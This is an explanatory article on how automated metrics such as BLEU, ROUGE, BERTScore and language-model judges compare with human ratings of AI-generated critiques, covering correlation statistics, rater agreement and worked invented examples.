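# How well automated text metrics track human judgement of generated critiques

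## Critiques, automated metrics and human ratings

A critique is a text that points out faults, and sometimes merits, in another work, such as a research paper, a piece of code or a painting. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write far more critiques than anyone could grade by hand. Researchers therefore often grade them with an automated metric, a score that a program computes from the text. To check whether the score is meaningful, researchers usually compare it with human ratings. A human rating is a score that a person gives a critique, either overall or on one dimension such as correctness or depth.

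### Where models write critiques

AI developers use critiques of model answers to revise the answers or to train models. One model answers a question, and another (or the same one) points out what is wrong with the answer. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) described such critiques as feedback that points out errors and makes suggestions the answering model can act on. In *EnGRICH* (2026), the model reads two answers to the same question, writes a critique, then picks one of them.

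Peer review is the most visible use of generated critiques. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, attached one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

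In code review, a reviewer comments on changes to a program before they are merged. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 comment threads from 300 open-source projects and found that AI agents had started 55.7% of the threads. The study included only projects where AI agents had reviewed at least 100 proposed changes, so this share can't be generalized to open source as a whole. Code review also offers a rough check that other fields lack, because one can see whether programmers took the advice. They adopted 16.6% of the agents' suggestions and 56.5% of the human reviewers'. Adoption rates don't directly measure the quality of suggestions, though, because a busy programmer may well ignore a sound one.

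Critiques of art and arguments can't be checked this way. In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 15 vision-language models write critiques of artworks from six cultural traditions. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected objections to short argumentative texts on subjects from voting systems to the philosophy of mind. They rated 951 of these objections by hand, including 478 written by models. They rated the arguments instead of the conclusions because nobody can look up whether a given theory of ethics is true.

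### Why people want an automated score

Rating a critique properly means understanding the work as well as the critique. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes for each short pair of position and objection. Scientific papers take far longer. Rating the reviews of 82 papers for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) took 45 scientists and 469 hours. Even one-line code comments take a lot of work in large numbers. For *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025), Jiang, Liu and colleagues kept only about one in thirteen of 16,780 human-written comments to save labour. They still had 5,164 comments to grade by hand, because four tools each generated one for every case kept. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists expense, slowness, and raters' biases and disagreements among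 the drawbacks of expert rating.

Automated metrics are needed even more in training, because no panel of experts could keep pace with a training run. In reinforcement learning, a program scores what the model writes, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well, so the model also learns the metric's errors. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a reviewing model this way, with an automated score of its reviews as the reward. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), one of the rewards is the average of six marks that a language model gives each piece of feedback, for qualities such as specificity and faithfulness.

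Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) write in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that human rating is still considered the gold standard for long generated texts, but they found that the share of papers using it has fallen. At the 2023 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, 192 of 289 papers on such texts (66%) used human raters. At the 2025 meeting, 351 of 806 (44%) did. These counts relied on language models to sort the papers.

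### What human raters judge

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study judged each criticism in up to three steps. They first decided whether it was correct, meaning that the problem exists in the paper and the reviewer stated it clearly. If it was correct, they rated it as significant, marginally significant (which includes typos and points of style) or not significant. Only if it passed both steps did they judge whether the reviewer had given enough evidence, such as a quotation from the paper. This order is sensible because there is no need to rate the importance of a false criticism.

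Cooper and colleagues divide a critique's importance into centrality and strength. Centrality is how much it would weaken the position if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. They multiply the two, so a product of 0.25 means, roughly, that a reader who had found the position convincing should lose a quarter of their confidence in it. Their rubric also has scores for correctness, clarity, "dead weight" (material that adds nothing to the argument) and whether the critique keeps to a single issue. The overall score starts from the product, and raters then adjust it for things like insight, errors and padding.

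Depth is harder to define. For art critiques, Yu and colleagues divide understanding of a work into five levels. The lower two cover what is visible and how the artist made it, and the upper three cover symbolism, historical context and philosophical aesthetics. Their depth score measures how well a critique interprets the work at the upper three levels.

The people who receive a critique are best placed to judge its usefulness. Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors and committee members, who marked their agreement with statements about each review on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, but also 0.38 points higher for overemphasising minor issues. Participation was voluntary, so the exact differences should be treated with some caution. Still, the pattern shows why it makes little sense to ask whether a metric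 agrees with "human judgement" in general, since the AI reviews would score better on a metric that tracked error-finding and worse on one that tracked a sense of proportion. Published work is often vague about what its human ratings measure. Mei and colleagues found that only about half of the papers they examined gave guidelines for the rating task or justified the choice of dimensions.

### Four kinds of automated score

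Overlap metrics measure how similar a critique's wording is to that of a reference critique, which is a critique of the same work, usually by a person, used as the standard. Some overlap metrics count shared words and phrases. Others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that "needless" and "unnecessary" count as similar. Reiter explains in *Automatic Evaluation*, a 2024 lecture, that all of these metrics depend on the assumption that similarity to a good reference can stand in for quality.

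A topic count uses a fixed list of topics or aspects instead of a reference. A program checks which of them the critique mentions, and the score is the share it finds. The program in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) looks for seven aspects of a picture, including composition, lighting and mood. It has 15 to 25 search patterns for each aspect and counts the aspect as mentioned if any pattern matches.

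Point matching breaks a critique into points, each a single self-contained criticism or statement. It can then measure how many of the reference critique's points the new critique also makes, and how many of the new critique's own points are sound. In 2024 Sun and colleagues used GPT-4 for both the splitting and the checking. Ryu and colleagues have since made the test of a critique's own points stricter. Each point must rest on correct premises and raise at least a moderate concern that one of the paper's main claims, or the central evidence for it, may not hold.

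A language-model judge is a language model that a researcher prompts to score critiques or pick the best of several. In *AesCanvas* (2026), the judge receives an image and five anonymous critiques, and marks each critique from 1 to 5 on criteria such as whether its claims rest on something visible in the image. The judge is instructed not to reward length or similarity to a hidden reference answer.

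In practice, these kinds of metric overlap. Point matching now usually uses a language model to decide whether two points make the same criticism, and some judges are given a reference critique for comparison, as Yu and colleagues' judge is.

### Validity and reliability

Depth, correctness and usefulness are constructs, the qualities that scores are meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which can be measured directly. To measure the depth of a critique, evaluators have to decide what depth means and then find something countable to represent it, and they can make a mistake at either step.

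Validity is evidence that a score reflects what people take it to measure. Reliability is the narrower matter of whether the same critique gets the same score again. Word count would be a perfectly reliable score for depth but a poor measure of it, since a long critique can be shallow. A language-model judge might track depth reasonably well on average but still give the same critique a 3 one day and a 4 the next.

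Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, link reliability and validity to different kinds of error. Random error, which scatters repeated scores, is a reliability problem, while systematic error, which pushes them in the same direction every time, is a validity problem. Averaging many scores reduces random error but not systematic error. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) states the rule from psychological testing that high reliability is necessary but not sufficient for high validity.

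*Measuring what Matters* (2025) sets out the standard forms of validity evidence. Face validity is just whether the test looks plausible. Content validity is whether it covers every important aspect of the construct, so a topic list for reviews of experiments would fail if it left out experimental design. Convergent validity means that the score correlates with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity means that it does not correlate with measures of something else. For example, a supposed depth score would be suspect if it followed length more closely than it followed experts' ratings of depth.

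Chehbouni and colleagues observe that early work on language-model judges relied mainly on agreement with human ratings, which is a form of convergent evidence. They object that the ratings may themselves be invalid. If the raters had vague instructions, or took "depth" to mean "sounds knowledgeable", a metric could agree with them closely without measuring the intended construct.

### An example: the tutoring app

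The following example is constructed. There is no such app and no such study.

> Report: This term 240 pupils signed up for a mathematics tutoring app. Their average mark rose from 61 at the start of term to 69 at the end (see figure), so the app works.

> Critique A: The sample of 240 pupils is rather small. "The app works" is too informal for a report. The axes of the figure need labels. The author should cite earlier research on tutoring apps.

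> Critique B: The report has no control group. Marks often rise over a term as pupils get used to a course, so a rise among app users alone does not show that the app caused it.

> Critique C: The control group was badly chosen. Marks often rise over a term as pupils get used to a course, so a rise of 8 points over that control group does not show that the app caused it.

> Reference critique: There was no control group, so nobody can tell whether marks would have risen by 8 points without the app. The users also chose to sign up, and pupils who choose extra tutoring may be keener than the rest.

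A control group would be similar pupils who did not use the app, and their marks would show what happens over a term without it. A careful reader would rank B first of the three critiques. The report's only argument is that marks rose while pupils were using the app. B accepts the rise but gives an ordinary reason why it might have happened anyway, which leaves the conclusion with very little support. On Cooper and colleagues' rubric, its centrality and strength would both be close to 1. All three critiques miss that the pupils chose to use the app, a problem that would remain even if the author added a control group of pupils who had never signed up.

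All four remarks in A are fair, but acting on them would leave the author no better off, because even with 2,400 pupils, tidy axes and a full bibliography, the report would have nothing to compare the 8 points with. Cooper and colleagues' rubric allows for such a critique, one that is entirely correct but does almost no damage because it consists of nitpicks.

C reads so much like B that someone skimming the two might miss the difference. But C objects to the choice of control group, and the report has no control group. The 8 points are a rise over the same pupils' earlier marks. C therefore fails the first question in Kim and colleagues' scheme, correctness. Some readers might still rank it above A because it at least addresses the right problem. Cooper and colleagues ran into this kind of dispute, over how much credit to give a critique that comes close to a good objection without quite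 making it. B ranks first however that dispute is settled.

Points of all three types are common in real reviews. Ryu and colleagues had a language model label 23,215 points from reviews of machine-learning papers, 62.4% of them written by people. The model labelled 27.1% as sound and substantive, like B's objection, and 27.9% as sound but not substantive, like A's remarks. It labelled the other 45.0% as unsound, like C's complaint, or at best doubtful.

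## What a correlation with human ratings shows, and what limits it

Researchers usually report how well a metric agrees with people as a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the metric's scores rise exactly in step with the human ratings, 0 means the two are unrelated, and −1 means they move in opposite directions. The coefficient depends not only on the metric but also on which critiques the researchers chose, whether they averaged the scores first, and how closely the raters agreed with each other, so the same metric can score 0.2 in one analysis and above 0.9 in another.

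### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

In this invented example, a rater and a metric each mark six critiques out of 10.

| Critique | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Metric score | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 7 |

Pearson's r measures how close the scores come to lying on a straight line. Both rows average 5. Each critique contributes its human rating's distance from 5 times its metric score's distance from 5, which for critique 1 is (−3) × (−1) = 3. The six products add up to 21. Dividing 21 by √(28 × 34), where 28 and 34 are the sums of the squared distances in the two rows, gives r = 21/30.9 = 0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1.

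Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores. In an example with six critiques, the rater ranks critique 1 last and the metric ranks it third from last, a difference of 2 places. The squared differences for all six critiques sum to 12. With no ties, rho is 1 − 6 × 12/(6 × 35) = 0.66.

Kendall's tau measures how often the metric and the rater put pairs of critiques in the same order. Six critiques make 15 pairs, and the metric orders 11 of them as the rater does and 4 the other way round, so tau is (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47. Tau is usually lower than rho on the same data, so a metric with a tau of 0.47 in one study may be just as good as one with a rho of 0.66 in another.

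Because Pearson's r uses the scores themselves, one extreme value can change it a lot. Suppose the metric had no upper limit and gave critique 5 a score of 39 instead of 9. The order of the critiques would be the same, so rho and tau would not change, but r would fall from 0.68 to 0.48.

### What r means in practice

The square of the correlation r is the share of the variance in human ratings that a linear prediction from the metric would account for. At r = 0.68, that share is 46%, which leaves more than half of the variance unexplained.

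Someone who wants to pick the better of two critiques may care more about how often the metric orders them correctly. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that the metric and the rater agree on the order of two randomly chosen critiques is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. For the six critiques above, the formula gives 74%, and the metric and the rater actually agreed on 11 of the 15 pairs, or 73%.

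| r | Variance explained | Chance of ordering two critiques correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 86% |

A metric that correlates at 0.5 with human ratings still puts one pair of critiques in three in the wrong order, compared with one in two for a coin toss. This error rate is an average over all pairs, including easy ones in which one critique is excellent and the other useless, so the metric will do worse than the table suggests on two critiques of similar quality.

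### Correlation and absolute agreement

A metric can correlate perfectly with human ratings and still score every critique wrongly. A lenient judge that halves the human rating and adds 5 would give the six critiques 6, 6.5, 7, 8, 8.5 and 9. All three coefficients would equal 1, but every score would be too high, by 4 points for the worst critique and 1 point for the best. If a website hid all critiques that scored below 5, it would hide three of the six using the human ratings and none using the judge's scores.

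The intraclass correlation (ICC) detects this. The version for absolute agreement between single scores, ICC(2,1), divides the variance from real differences between critiques by the total variance, which includes variance from one rater being more generous than another. For the lenient judge, differences between critiques account for a variance of 2.8, the difference in generosity for 3.0, and the remaining mismatch for 0.7. The ICC is therefore 2.8/6.5 = 0.43, although r is 1.

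Yu and colleagues chose the ICC for their art critiques because they wanted to know whether two kinds of score were interchangeable on a shared scale. This mattered because the average marks of the eight judge models they tried ranged from 3.42 to 4.52 out of 5. A correlation is enough for ranking critiques, since the ranking doesn't change if a judge gives higher marks overall. The ICC is the better guide when applying a pass mark or comparing scores from two different judges.

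### Single critiques and whole systems

A critique-level correlation measures how well a metric distinguishes good critiques from bad ones, while a system-level correlation measures how well it distinguishes good critique-writing systems from bad ones. Researchers compute the system-level correlation by averaging the metric's scores and the human ratings over each system's critiques, then correlating the two averages across systems.

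System-level correlations are usually much higher than correlations over single critiques because averaging cancels out random errors. Suppose that systems differ in true average quality with a variance of 1, and that the human rating and the metric score of any single critique each contain an error with a variance of 4, with the two errors unrelated. The correlation over single critiques is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Averaging over 10 critiques per system reduces the error variance to 0.4 and raises the correlation to 1/1.4 = 0.71. With 100 critiques per system, the correlation reaches 1/1.04 = 0.96. Averaging doesn't make the metric any better at judging a single critique, and it wouldn't remove a systematic error, such as favouring one system's writing style.

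Most of the research on this question comes from machine translation and summarisation, where researchers have compared metrics with human ratings for about two decades. *The illusion of a perfect metric*, a 2025 review, lists as a recurring finding that metrics correlate better with human ratings over systems than over single outputs. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021), a version of ROUGE, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, correlated with human ratings at about 0.6 over systems and 0.3 over single summaries. Critiques show the same pattern. In *CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2024), a GPT-4o judge marked code reviews for relevance, and its marks correlated with human ratings at a rho of 0.98 over nine review-writing systems and 0.61 over single reviews.

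The scores behind a "critique-level" correlation can be grouped in different ways. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) lists three: item by item, system by system, or all in one pool. The choice matters if, for example, weak papers get sharper critiques because they have more to criticise. A metric that only detected weak papers would then correlate well with human ratings in the pooled calculation. But it would correlate poorly among critiques of the same paper, which is the comparison an editor choosing between two reviews needs.

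The best metric can also differ between the two levels. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 language pairs from the metrics contest at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Metrics based on large language models were best at ranking translation systems, but three older metrics that compare a translation with a reference did better on single passages. The organisers called this result surprising and said it needed further analysis. A metric for critiques is therefore best chosen by its results at the level where it will be used.

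### Why ten systems are too few

A system-level correlation has one data point per system, no matter how many critiques each system wrote. With ten systems and an observed r of 0.6, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from −0.05 to 0.89. The same r over 300 independent critiques would give an interval from 0.52 to 0.67. Across Naik and colleagues' nine systems, the overlap metric chrF++ reached a rho of 0.60, which was not statistically significant.

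In 2021, Deutsch and colleagues measured this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random, with repeats, and recomputing the correlation each time. For ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, the 95% interval for tau ran from −0.09 to 0.84 on a set of 16 summarisation systems. A tau of −0.09 would mean the metric orders more than half of all pairs of systems wrongly, while 0.84 would mean it orders fewer than one in ten wrongly. On an older set with 58 systems, the interval was narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

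Their paper also shows that redrawing only the documents, while keeping the systems fixed, makes the interval too narrow, because more of the variation comes from the systems. In a test with one metric, nominal 95% intervals made this way contained the correlation for fresh systems and documents only 58% to 70% of the time, compared with 82% to 98% when both were redrawn. A study of critiques therefore can't make up for having few systems by rating more critiques from each.

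Even well-funded evaluations include few systems. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) reports that the 2023 and 2024 WMT data contain 12 to 26 translation systems for each language pair it analysed, compared with hundreds or thousands of passages.

### Outliers

One very bad system can make a useless metric look excellent. Suppose four systems have human averages of 6, 7, 7 and 8 and metric averages of 7, 6, 8 and 7. The correlation is exactly 0. Adding a fifth system with a human average and a metric average of 1 raises the correlation to 0.94, but this only shows that the metric can distinguish a very bad system from the others.

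Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that outliers inflated some metrics' correlations with human ratings in the WMT 2019 results. Across 22 English-to-German translation systems, the metric YiSi-2 correlated with human ratings at 0.92. When they left out the two systems with outlying human ratings, the correlation fell to −0.01. BLEU, the best-known overlap metric in translation, fell from 0.97 to 0.81. The outliers had therefore made an uninformative metric look almost as good as a fairly informative one.

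Outliers can also lower a correlation. For translation from Gujarati into English, YiSi-2's correlation with human ratings rose from −0.57 to 0.82 when Mathur and colleagues left out one of 11 systems. Misjudging a terrible system is a real failure, so it is safer to report both figures than only the one without the outlier.

The same paper shows how erratic correlations are when they are computed on very few systems. BLEU's correlation with the human ratings was 1 for the German-to-English systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth, although the two sets had three of their four systems in common.

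### A narrow range of quality

Correlations shrink when the critiques being compared are of similar quality. Suppose that human ratings and metric scores each equal true quality plus an independent error with a variance of 1. If true quality has a variance of 4, the correlation is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If all the critiques come from similar models and the variance of true quality is only 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, even though the metric's errors are no larger.

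Researchers mostly use metrics for a harder task, checking whether a new system is slightly better than the last one. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found that a typical summarisation paper reported an improvement of about 0.5 ROUGE points. Over all pairs of systems, the tau between ROUGE and human ratings was 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on another. Over pairs within 0.5 points of each other, it was 0.08 and 0. For BERTScore, which compares embeddings, tau on the first dataset fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth.

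These low figures call for caution because few pairs of systems were that close, and the human ratings did not rank the systems reliably either. When Deutsch and colleagues redrew the rated documents at random, the human rankings from two draws agreed with a tau of at most about 0.85. Mathur and colleagues add that a falling correlation among the best systems does not prove that metrics fail on high-quality work. They slid a window of fixed size from the worst translation systems to the best and found that the correlation varied widely but did not consistently decline.

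How researchers pick their examples has a similar effect. In the 2021 study, correlations were generally higher on a dataset of summaries chosen for their wide spread of metric scores than on one of summaries chosen at random. At WMT25, people rated only the half of the source texts on which the systems' translations differed most, which was a sensible use of scarce raters but made the systems easier to tell apart. Likewise, a critique metric will correlate better with human ratings on a mix of expert reviews and deliberately spoiled ones than on the output of similar models.

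### Ties

Human raters often use a scale with five steps or fewer, so many critiques get the same rating. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues point out in *Beyond correlation* (2024) that researchers still dispute how well rank correlations handle these ties. The usual version of Kendall's coefficient, tau-b, is (P − Q)/√((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)). P and Q are the numbers of pairs that the metric orders correctly and wrongly, and T and U are the numbers of pairs tied only in the metric and only in the human ratings.

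Suppose the rater had instead labeled critiques 1 and 2 "poor", 3 and 4 "fair", and 5 and 6 "good". Three pairs are now ties. The metric orders 11 of the other 12 correctly, so tau-b is (11 − 1)/√(12 × 15) = 0.75, up from 0.47 on the finer scale. The critiques and the metric are the same, but tau-b rises because three of the metric's four mistakes were between critiques that now share a label. The ties also limit a metric that gives no ties of its own to a tau-b of 0.89, even if it orders all 12 pairs correctly.

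For these reasons, WMT no longer relies on plain correlations. For single passages, Lavie and colleagues used a measure of pairwise accuracy that gives a metric credit for predicting ties and sets the margin within which two of its scores count as equal. For systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how strongly the human ratings and the metric's scores each support the conclusion that one system is better than another. A metric therefore loses little for ranking two systems in the wrong order when people can barely tell them apart.

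### The limit set by human disagreement

No metric can correlate perfectly with raters who don't agree with themselves or each other. Psychologists express this through reliability as a number, the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from real differences and not from random error. If half of the variance in human ratings is random, their reliability is 0.5. The attenuation formula then gives the correlation that researchers should expect to see:

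observed r = true r × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the human ratings)

An overlap metric always gives the same text the same score, so its reliability is 1. If its true correlation with quality is 0.8 and the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √0.5, or about 0.57. The metric would order 80% of pairs correctly by true quality, but would appear to be right on only 69% when checked against the ratings. Even a perfect metric could not get an observed correlation above 0.71. If a language-model judge has the same true correlation but its scores vary from run to run, giving it a reliability of 0.8, its observed correlation would be 0.51.

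Averaging the scores of several raters makes them more reliable, which raises the observed correlation. If one rater has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75, and the correlation rises from 0.57 to 0.69. A metric tested against three raters per critique can therefore look better than an equally good one tested against a single rater.

The formula also explains why a common comparison is misleading. Two raters who each have a reliability of 0.5 correlate with each other at only 0.5, because both sets of ratings contain errors. The metric in the example correlates with each of them at 0.57. A paper could therefore truthfully report that the metric agreed with people better than people agreed with each other, even though the metric's true correlation with quality is well short of perfect.

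Running the formula backwards to correct a low correlation for human error works only if the errors in the two sets of scores are unrelated. If the raters and the metric both give longer critiques undeservedly high scores, this shared error raises the correlation, and the correction would inflate it further. Low reliability can also produce impossible values. For example, an observed r of 0.6 with a reliability of 0.3 would imply a true correlation of 1.1.

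### How far raters of critiques agree

Studies of critiques mostly report agreement between raters with coefficients that adjust for chance. Cohen's kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so two raters who give a 3 and a 4 get more credit than two who give a 1 and a 5. Krippendorff's alpha is similar and works with many kinds of rating. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently.

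| Study | What the raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 299 art critiques, all five dimensions | weighted kappa 0.43 |
| | Surface dimensions (coverage, writing quality) | weighted kappa 0.54 |
| | Deeper dimensions (depth, accuracy, fit with the culture) | weighted kappa 0.35 |
| Kim and colleagues | Correctness of 908 criticisms of scientific papers | 85.8% agreement, kappa 0.28, AC1 0.82 |
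| | Significance of 743 of them, on three levels | 59.9% agreement, kappa 0.31, AC1 0.44 |
| | Sufficiency of evidence for 583 of them | 88.0% agreement, kappa 0.12, AC1 0.86 |
| Naik and colleagues | 100 code reviews, for conciseness, comprehensiveness and relevance | alpha 0.85 to 0.89 |

Raters of the art critiques agreed less on how well a critique interprets than on what it covers. The 95% intervals for agreement were 0.48 to 0.58 on the surface dimensions and 0.31 to 0.39 on the deeper ones, so they do not overlap. The scientists agreed more than 85% of the time on whether a criticism was correct and on whether it had enough evidence, but they disagreed 40% of the time on how much a correct criticism mattered. Depth and importance are often what people most want a metric to measure, but human ratings of them are the weakest standard for testing one. If a metric correlates less with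 ratings of depth than with ratings of coverage, the gap may come partly from disagreement among the raters.

The set-up explains much of the higher agreement on code reviews. Both raters were among the paper's authors, and they worked from a shared codebook and the same corrected list of points that a review of each code change ought to address. Rating comprehensiveness therefore mostly meant checking the review against the list. The high alpha shows that this procedure is repeatable, but not that two programmers working independently would agree on what belonged on the list. The list also overlapped with the one that Naik and colleagues' own metric used. They argue that this did not bias the ratings, because the raters could add and remove points.

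### Why kappa and AC1 diverge

Kim and colleagues' two measures of agreement on correctness appear to conflict, although both describe the same ratings. The kappa of 0.28 counts as only "fair" on a widely used scale, while the AC1 of 0.82 counts as "almost perfect".

An invented example shows how this happens. Two scientists judge 100 criticisms, and each marks 90 as correct and 10 as incorrect. They agree that 83 are correct and 3 are incorrect, so they agree on 86%. For kappa, chance agreement is the rate they would reach if each assigned the same 90 and 10 labels at random, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The observed 86% is barely higher, so kappa is only (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.22. AC1 uses a different estimate of chance agreement, which shrinks as one label becomes more dominant. Here it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, so AC1 is (0.86 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.83.

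Statisticians call the low value of kappa in such cases the kappa paradox, and Kim and colleagues chose AC1 as their main coefficient because of it. For testing metrics, though, the low kappa is informative. At least one of the two invented scientists marked 17 criticisms as incorrect, but they agreed on only 3 of those. They rarely differ about a typical criticism because most criticisms are correct, but they often disagree about which ones are wrong. A metric built to catch false criticisms would therefore have few agreed examples to learn from, however high the AC1 is.

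The same example shows why these coefficients can't simply go into the attenuation formula. With a true correlation of 0.8, a "reliability" of 0.22 predicts an observed correlation of 0.38, while one of 0.83 predicts 0.73 for the same raters. Reliability in the formula is the share of variance that comes from real differences between critiques, which neither kappa nor AC1 is designed to estimate. Both also describe single raters, whereas researchers often correlate a metric with the average of two or three. An ICC computed on the ratings the researchers actually used would be closer, provided it matches the number of raters they averaged. An ICC that counts differences in raters' generosity as error may still be too low, because those differences don't always reduce a correlation.

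### When no single rating is the truth

The attenuation formula treats every disagreement between raters as error around one true score. That is reasonable when a tired rater misses a sentence, but less so when two art critics hold different views about what makes an interpretation deep. If one gives a 2 and the other a 5, the average is a score neither would defend, yet a metric that matches it counts as fully accurate.

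Elangovan and colleagues studied how human disagreement affects the usual comparisons between people and machines. In their main example, five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, is contradicted by it, or neither. Over all the items, people agreed with each other with an alpha of 0.70, and Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, agreed with the human majority with an alpha of 0.72, so the model seemed as good as a person. They then divided the items by how much the people agreed. On the most disputed items, the model's alpha was 0.37 and the people's was 0.04. On the items where all five people gave the same answer, the model's alpha was 0.83, compared with 1 for the people.

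People scored 1 by construction, because these were the items on which they were unanimous. But a model that really followed the human majority should also have scored close to 1. The model appeared to equal people because of the disputed items, on which almost any label seems to do as well as a person's. If two people disagree, a random third label can't agree with them less than they agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that even random labels can appear to match people when enough items are disputed.

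They also reanalysed GPT-4's relevance ratings for 1,600 summaries, each of which three experts had rated from 1 to 5. GPT-4's rho was 0.42 against one expert, 0.53 against the median of the three and 0.59 against their mean. Its alpha against the median was only 0.25, because alpha falls when raters use the scale differently. A paper could report any of these numbers as GPT-4's agreement with people.

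Elangovan and colleagues propose a supplementary measure that keeps all the ratings. It groups the texts by their median human rating and, within each group, compares the full distributions of human and machine ratings using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between distributions. A value of 0 means the distributions are identical. If experts typically split between 2, 3 and 5 on critiques with a median of 3, a judge that rates every such critique 3 matches the median every time but does badly on this measure.

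Looking at the spreads can expose faults that a correlation hides. A judge based on Mistral Large 2 had a rho of 0.56 with the experts' median ratings of coherence. It never gave a summary a 1 and almost never gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. The measure can also miss faults, because a judge could produce the right mix of ratings within a group but attach them to the wrong texts. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting correlations, with separate figures for the texts on which people agree and those on which they don't.

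## Word overlap and similarity to a reference critique

Overlap metrics are the oldest automated scores for generated text, and researchers still report them for critiques because they take almost no compute. BLEU comes from machine translation and ROUGE from summarisation, where two good outputs for the same input usually have much the same content, whereas two good critiques of the same paper often contain different points.

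### How the metrics work

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "control group" is a 2-gram. BLEU starts from the share of a critique's 1-grams that also occur in the reference critique, and does the same for 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so a critique gains nothing by repeating "the". The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, p₁ to p₄, times a brevity penalty (BP):

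BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The penalty is 1 if the critique is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is exp(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the critique in words. Without the penalty, a very short critique could score highly by containing only a phrase from the reference. Many papers multiply the result by 100.

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) explains that standard BLEU adds up matches over a whole collection of texts before calculating the share of word sequences that match. When BLEU is applied to a single text, having no matches at any one of the sequence lengths it counts makes the whole score zero. Researchers therefore use smoothed versions to score texts one at a time.

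The ROUGE family of metrics includes ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and ROUGE-L, which uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines ROUGE-L as the length of this list divided by the number of words in the reference. This is recall, the share of the reference matched in the critique. Dividing by the length of the critique instead gives precision, and many papers report the F-measure, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

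BERTScore replaces exact matches with embeddings. Zhang and colleagues' example is the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". To avoid such mistakes, BERTScore works as follows:

1. A language model turns every token (a word or a piece of one) in both texts into an embedding that also depends on the surrounding sentence.
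2. For each token in the reference, the program finds the most similar token in the critique by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The average of these best matches is the recall.
3. The same calculation starting from the critique's tokens gives the precision, and the F-measure combines the two.

Even unrelated sentences get fairly high raw BERTScore values. Zhang and colleagues therefore took the average score b of a million random sentence pairs and rescaled each score to (score − b)/(1 − b). This makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change how BERTScore ranks texts.

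### A false critique with the same score as a true one

The tutoring-app example shows what these calculations miss. Critique A contains only nitpicks, B correctly objects that the report has no control group, and C wrongly objects to how the author chose one. The reference critique has 39 words. In the table, words match only if they have the same spelling, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| | A (nitpicks) | B (true) | C (false) |
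|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 33 | 34 | 37 |
| Words shared with the reference | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| ROUGE-1, F-measure | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Longest common subsequence | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| ROUGE-L, recall | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ROUGE-L, F-measure | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

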